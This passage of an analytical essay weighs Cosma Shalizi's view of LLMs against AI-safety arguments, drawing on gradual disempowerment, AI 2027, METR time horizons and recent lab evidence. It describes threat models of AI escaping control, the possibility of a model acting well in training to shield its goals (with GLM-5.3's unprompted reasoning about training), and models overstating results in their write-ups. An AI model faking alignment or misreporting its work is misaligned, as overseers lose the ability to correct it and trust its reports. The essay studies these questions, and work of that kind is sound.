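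Shalizi could make a good reply. Miles's model describes a brainstorming session, but a market doesn't work by picking anyone's best idea. Prices coordinate millions of decisions, and the resulting pattern of production may be one that no participant proposed or could describe. In the model, everyone also starts afresh, whereas Barzun's "intellect" accumulates. Einstein, for example, used geometry that Bernhard Riemann and others had developed decades earlier. Given enough time, a tradition raises the mean, which matters more than the number of people.

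This reply successfully defends the claim that institutions do things no individual could, but it doesn't show that they are the most capable systems we will ever meet. An AI that learned from the same tradition would start from the same raised mean. The disagreement is then again about whether LLMs, or their successors, can add to a tradition or only give people access to it.

### What happens when institutions stop needing people

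Farrell and Shalizi also complain that the "rationalism" behind much thinking about AI starts from individual rational agents and has only recently begun to consider how large collectives behave. It doesn't apply to Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who start from institutions and still conclude that AI poses an existential risk. Their scenario, "gradual disempowerment", requires neither a sudden takeover nor machines that plot against people.

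"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human labor and thought. That dependence gives them a reason to keep people healthy, educated and fairly content, though we hardly notice it because we have never lived without it. If AI does more of the work, both kinds of influence weaken. For example, illness and strikes among workers hurt a government that relies on taxes from wages, but it could ignore them if its taxes came from automated companies instead.

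The process could reinforce itself. Where an institution already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively than human staff would. Companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence politics and culture, and the resulting changes could make it easier to replace more workers. Kulveit and colleagues write that people might eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes permanently, and perhaps even lose the means to stay alive.

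This is the safety argument closest to Shalizi's own. It concerns what happens when the cold, expanding systems of his 2010 post lose what has so far limited the damage they do. He can't dismiss it as a myth about a machine that wakes up, and it doesn't depend on whether LLMs have goals.

The best answer from Shalizi's side is that AI won't be able to replace people in institutions as thoroughly as the scenario requires. Farrell and Shalizi argue this for bureaucracies, using an example from Herbert Simon and his co-authors. The Work Projects Administration, a New Deal agency, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. No common scale measures the two goals, so there is no correct answer for a machine to compute. As Ben Recht puts it, "you can't optimize a trade-off." Officials at every level settle such conflicts by adjusting to one another, and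 they often revise the goals in the process.

This is a convincing account of why AI would govern badly, but leaders may still replace officials with it. Farrell and Shalizi's essay contains evidence that some would like to. They quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who wrote in 2025 that orders get distorted as they pass down through an organization. He expected that with AI, executives would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would ask how high. Officials sometimes distort orders because they are lazy or corrupt, and sometimes because they know the orders would hurt people. An institution staffed by obedient agents would lose the members who might refuse, who were one of the main reasons for thinking corporations safer than AI.

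Jedlička (2026) offers a second answer, from the sociology of technology, in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that scenarios like this one are too deterministic. They include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down, as though people would not organize to prevent a catastrophe. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. He also thinks belief in advanced AI could cause upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives, much as a rumor of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank when depositors rush to withdraw their money.

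Jedlička is surely right that people will resist, and Shalizi's remedy of playing institutions off against one another depends on that resistance. But resistance is strongest while employers still need workers and governments still need taxpayers. If people wait until the harm is obvious, they may have much less to bargain with. So Jedlička's criticism makes the outcome less certain but doesn't show that it is unlikely.

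### The quarrel over "normal technology"

Alexander returned to the subject in 2025, when he and four others wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies use AI to speed up AI research until the systems surpass people and escape control. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took nearly the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity and computers did, because organizations have to change before they can use it well. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies partly on mid-20th-century technology. They also doubt that a superintelligence would be much better at forecasting human affairs than a well-trained team with simple tools, and they don't think better technical design can remove the obstacles to building and using powerful AI.

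Alexander disagreed in a reply that Farrell calls "grumpy". Farrell comments on the dispute in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, which he wrote without Shalizi. He thinks both sides leave out too much, because *AI 2027* treats the social effects of AI as a sideshow, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect large ones but say little about what they will be. Farrell prefers to see AI as part of a "Slow Singularity", in which each new technology sets off a political struggle over who benefits.

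Farrell insists that his view is not a compromise between *AI 2027* and Narayanan and Kapoor, though he finds it much easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's side. He says it starts from different assumptions than either of theirs, so it doesn't refute *AI 2027*. Someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within a few decades will reasonably care about that first, however well Farrell describes everything else. The obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe answer *AI 2027* more directly, because they would slow the runaway it depends on. They offer less protection against gradual disempowerment, which could happen at the pace of ordinary office automation.

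## The points of disagreement and the evidence on each

All of Shalizi's known writing on LLMs predates the results of autumn 2026. His last post on the subject at Three-Toed Sloth is from March. He revised his notebook on "attention" in April, and his essay with Farrell for the Knight First Amendment Institute appeared in May. He doesn't seem to have commented since then on AI agents or on the mathematical proofs that AI has found. So the new evidence tests what he thought in the spring, and he may have changed his mind since.

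### Whether LLMs plan and pursue goals

If LLMs only sample likely text, as Shalizi holds, they should do badly at long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones and for which few people have written down anything similar. AI-safety writers instead expect that developers who reward models for results will get systems that choose means to an end, over longer and longer tasks.

The rewarding works by reinforcement learning. A developer lets the model attempt a task many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model so that the text of high-scoring attempts becomes more probable. Suppose a model writes a working repair for a certain bug once in 100 tries, and a program can test each repair. If *p*(*y*) is the old probability of an answer *y*, and *r*(*y*) is its score, one standard form of the training aims for new probabilities proportional to

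*p*(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*) ÷ β),

where β controls how closely the model must stick to the old probabilities. Let a working repair score 1 and a broken one 0. With β at 0.145, each working repair gets about 1,000 times as much weight as before, and the model's success rate goes from 1% to 91%.

In a footnote on his blog, Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi describes extra training as "tilting" the distribution of the training text. The formula is such a tilt, so a model that has had this training is still a sampler. But the same probabilities also maximize the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the original distribution. Since the same mathematics can be described as sampling or as score-seeking, calling a model a sampler can't show that it pursues no goal. Nor does the formula show that the model has the score as its own goal, which could only be established by looking inside the model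 or watching what it does.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote verse. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and it supplied a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activity corresponding to "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had produced any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise until it neared the end of the line and then find a rhyme. When they suppressed the activity for "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", the model wrote a different line that led up to "green".

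The model had selected an ending and fitted the earlier words to it, which is planning in the ordinary sense, though only over a single line. A good next-word predictor should do this, because a line's likely ending helps predict the words before it. Shalizi was probably right that such behavior is a by-product of predicting text, but that doesn't mean the planning is only apparent.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how long a task they can handle. Its method, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to have skilled professionals do most of the tasks first and to take the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of the form

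success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *t* is the length of the task and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures difficulty, and agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour math problems don't make a thousand-hour task. Debugging a complicated system might make a very long one, because each repair can reveal a problem that makes sense only in light of the earlier repairs.

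The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold every year. A system probably needs something that functions as a plan to get through a day or more of connected work.

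The exact lengths of the time horizons are uncertain. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. He found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

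A bigger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people in the comparison were new to the material. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. His figures imply a horizon of about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about 9 minutes inside Google. He finds that benchmark scores for the same models would suggest horizons more than 30 times as long.

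By OpenAI's figures, agents complete nearly half of three-hour tasks but reach an 80% success rate only on 12-minute ones. Their success therefore falls very slowly as tasks get longer, which suggests that length is probably not why they fail. Vague instructions could produce this pattern, as could tasks that nobody could complete as assigned. If the agents couldn't plan, their success rate should drop much more sharply.

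Farrell and Shalizi's best evidence on the other side is *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), by Hägele and colleagues. A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. The researchers therefore ran models on the same tasks many times and divided the errors into bias, which remains after averaging the answers, and variance, the scatter between attempts. They call the share of the total error that comes from variance "incoherence". Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has an incoherence of 0. One that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but an incoherence of 1.

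Hägele and colleagues found that, in all the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning or acting. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. This fits a joke in another of Shalizi's footnotes, that an LLM does have one goal, to forget its prompt. If it generated text forever, its output would settle into the same long-run mixture whatever the prompt.

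Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall. If squared bias falls from 80 to 2 and variance from 20 to 8, incoherence rises from 20% to 80%, although total error has fallen by nine-tenths. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, and found that the larger ones learned the goal faster than they learned to achieve it reliably, which means they had a goal but pursued it unreliably.

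Shalizi used a thermostat as his minimum standard for having a goal. A coding agent meets this standard, at least for the duration of a task, if it runs a program's tests, reads the failures and revises the program until the tests pass. He might answer that the feedback loop belongs to the software around the model, though the model supplies every correction.

Goals that outlast a task would matter more for existential risk, and one recent finding suggests that models may have them. The Chinese company Z.ai trained its model GLM-5.3 by reinforcement learning on tasks in simulated workspaces (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). While reading transcripts of standard tests for the safety lab Apollo Research, Højmark and Newman noticed that the model's written reasoning occasionally discussed how its actions might affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape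 Future Behavior*, 2026). Some passages raised the possibility that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. Nobody had asked the model about this, and the test environments didn't mention training.

The model seemed to be protecting goals it assumed its developers wanted. A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training wouldn't change those goals, and then act on them afterward.

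The sampler account is less alarming. It holds that a model might be reproducing some of the large amount people have written about AI systems that scheme to preserve their goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model's reasoning about how to earn rewards became more elaborate. If GLM-5.3 is only echoing its training text, such passages should be about as common before reinforcement learning as after it, whereas if Højmark and Newman are right, the passages should become more common as reinforcement learning goes on. Checking this requires copies of the model from several stages of training, which outsiders seldom get. Evidence that a model behaved differently whenever it concluded it was in training would be stronger still.

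### Whether they can go beyond the written record

In another footnote to the 2025 post, Shalizi wondered whether large models, like markets and sciences, might do things that no individual mind could. "I have no idea what those feats might be", he wrote, adding that maybe we would find out. By March 2026 he was telling people to expect access to what others had already written, which excludes anything really new. Those who fear superintelligence expect original discoveries, including ones about how to build better AI.

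On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, implies that the number of primes below *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than the square root of *x*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take 590 days, compared with less than three for a 76,000-line version posted on November 25.

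Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years, so Claude can't have retrieved one. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," according to the account Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This is very good evidence that an LLM can contribute something new to mathematics, though poor evidence that Claude could have started without guidance. The proof builds on what earlier mathematicians recorded, but so does every human proof, and nobody considers those a kind of library search.

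Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

Epoch, a research group, tested originality more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. This is hard to reconcile with the view that models need only checkable answers to succeed, because experiments can check whether a training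 method works. But each experiment takes time and money, so a model gets far fewer tries than it does at proving theorems.

The human method is a demanding comparison because Epoch picked one that had already succeeded. Most human researchers with the same budget would presumably fail to match it too. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. Their results are hard to interpret because they had already been exposed to the method.

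Epoch's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) tests work closer to everyday research. Staff graded six recent models by hand on tasks from Epoch's own work, and no model met the standard for an employee on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

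METR got similar results when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the best recent models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

This is roughly the behavior one would expect from Shalizi's "mechanized tradition", and it appears in work where nobody can check an answer automatically. His account therefore describes current models fairly well when they have to decide what is worth doing, but badly when they have a hard problem and a way to tell whether they have solved it.

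Shalizi himself gives an example of how a model might move away from the common stock, though in this case too a person decided what was interesting. A hobbyist trained a model almost entirely on its own earlier output until it was generating pictures of a fantasy world, and these are nearly the only AI images Shalizi has found artistically interesting.

A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before some date and see whether it makes the discoveries people made afterward. The model would have to choose its own problems, because picking out a promising question is part of the discovery. For the Riemann proof, the full exchange between Alpöge and Claude would show who contributed which ideas.

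### Whether they still need people

Markets and bureaucracies can't run without people, and Farrell and Shalizi expect that institutions that use LLMs will still need officials to settle conflicts between goals. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions will depend less and less on people. AI companies are a good place to look for early signs of this, since they use LLMs more heavily than anyone else.

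In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. It attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organizational investment.

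These facts are compatible because the share of changes that need a human can stay the same while the amount of human work falls substantially. For a rough calculation, suppose every change used to take the same amount of human time, and AI has reduced that to zero for the 12% that need nobody. People still do 88% of the original work, so the whole goes about 14% faster (1 ÷ 0.88). If AI also halved the time people spend on each of the other changes, the work would go about 2.3 times as fast, and 88% of changes would still need a human.

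In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. This seems to contradict the October statement, but "recursive self-improvement" is a loose term that may cover any case of AI helping to build its successor, even when people steer nearly every change. His remark is therefore weak evidence that the lab needs its staff less than it did in October.

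OpenAI describes a similar division of labor. It announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

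The strongest evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic, where METR had unusual access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Mowshowitz infers that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. Naam wants Anthropic to publish the sort of internal data that OpenAI has released. If all three companies reported the human hours behind each unit of progress for successive generations of models, it would be much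 easier to tell whether people are becoming less necessary.

Such figures would show how much AI research depends on human researchers, which is only part of what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Markets and states depend on millions of people, but an AI company needs only a few thousand well-paid specialists. Even if 88% of its code changes always needed a human, that would give other people no leverage over the company. A better measure of everyone else's position is the share of company output and government revenue that comes from human work, and whether people are treated worse where that share falls.
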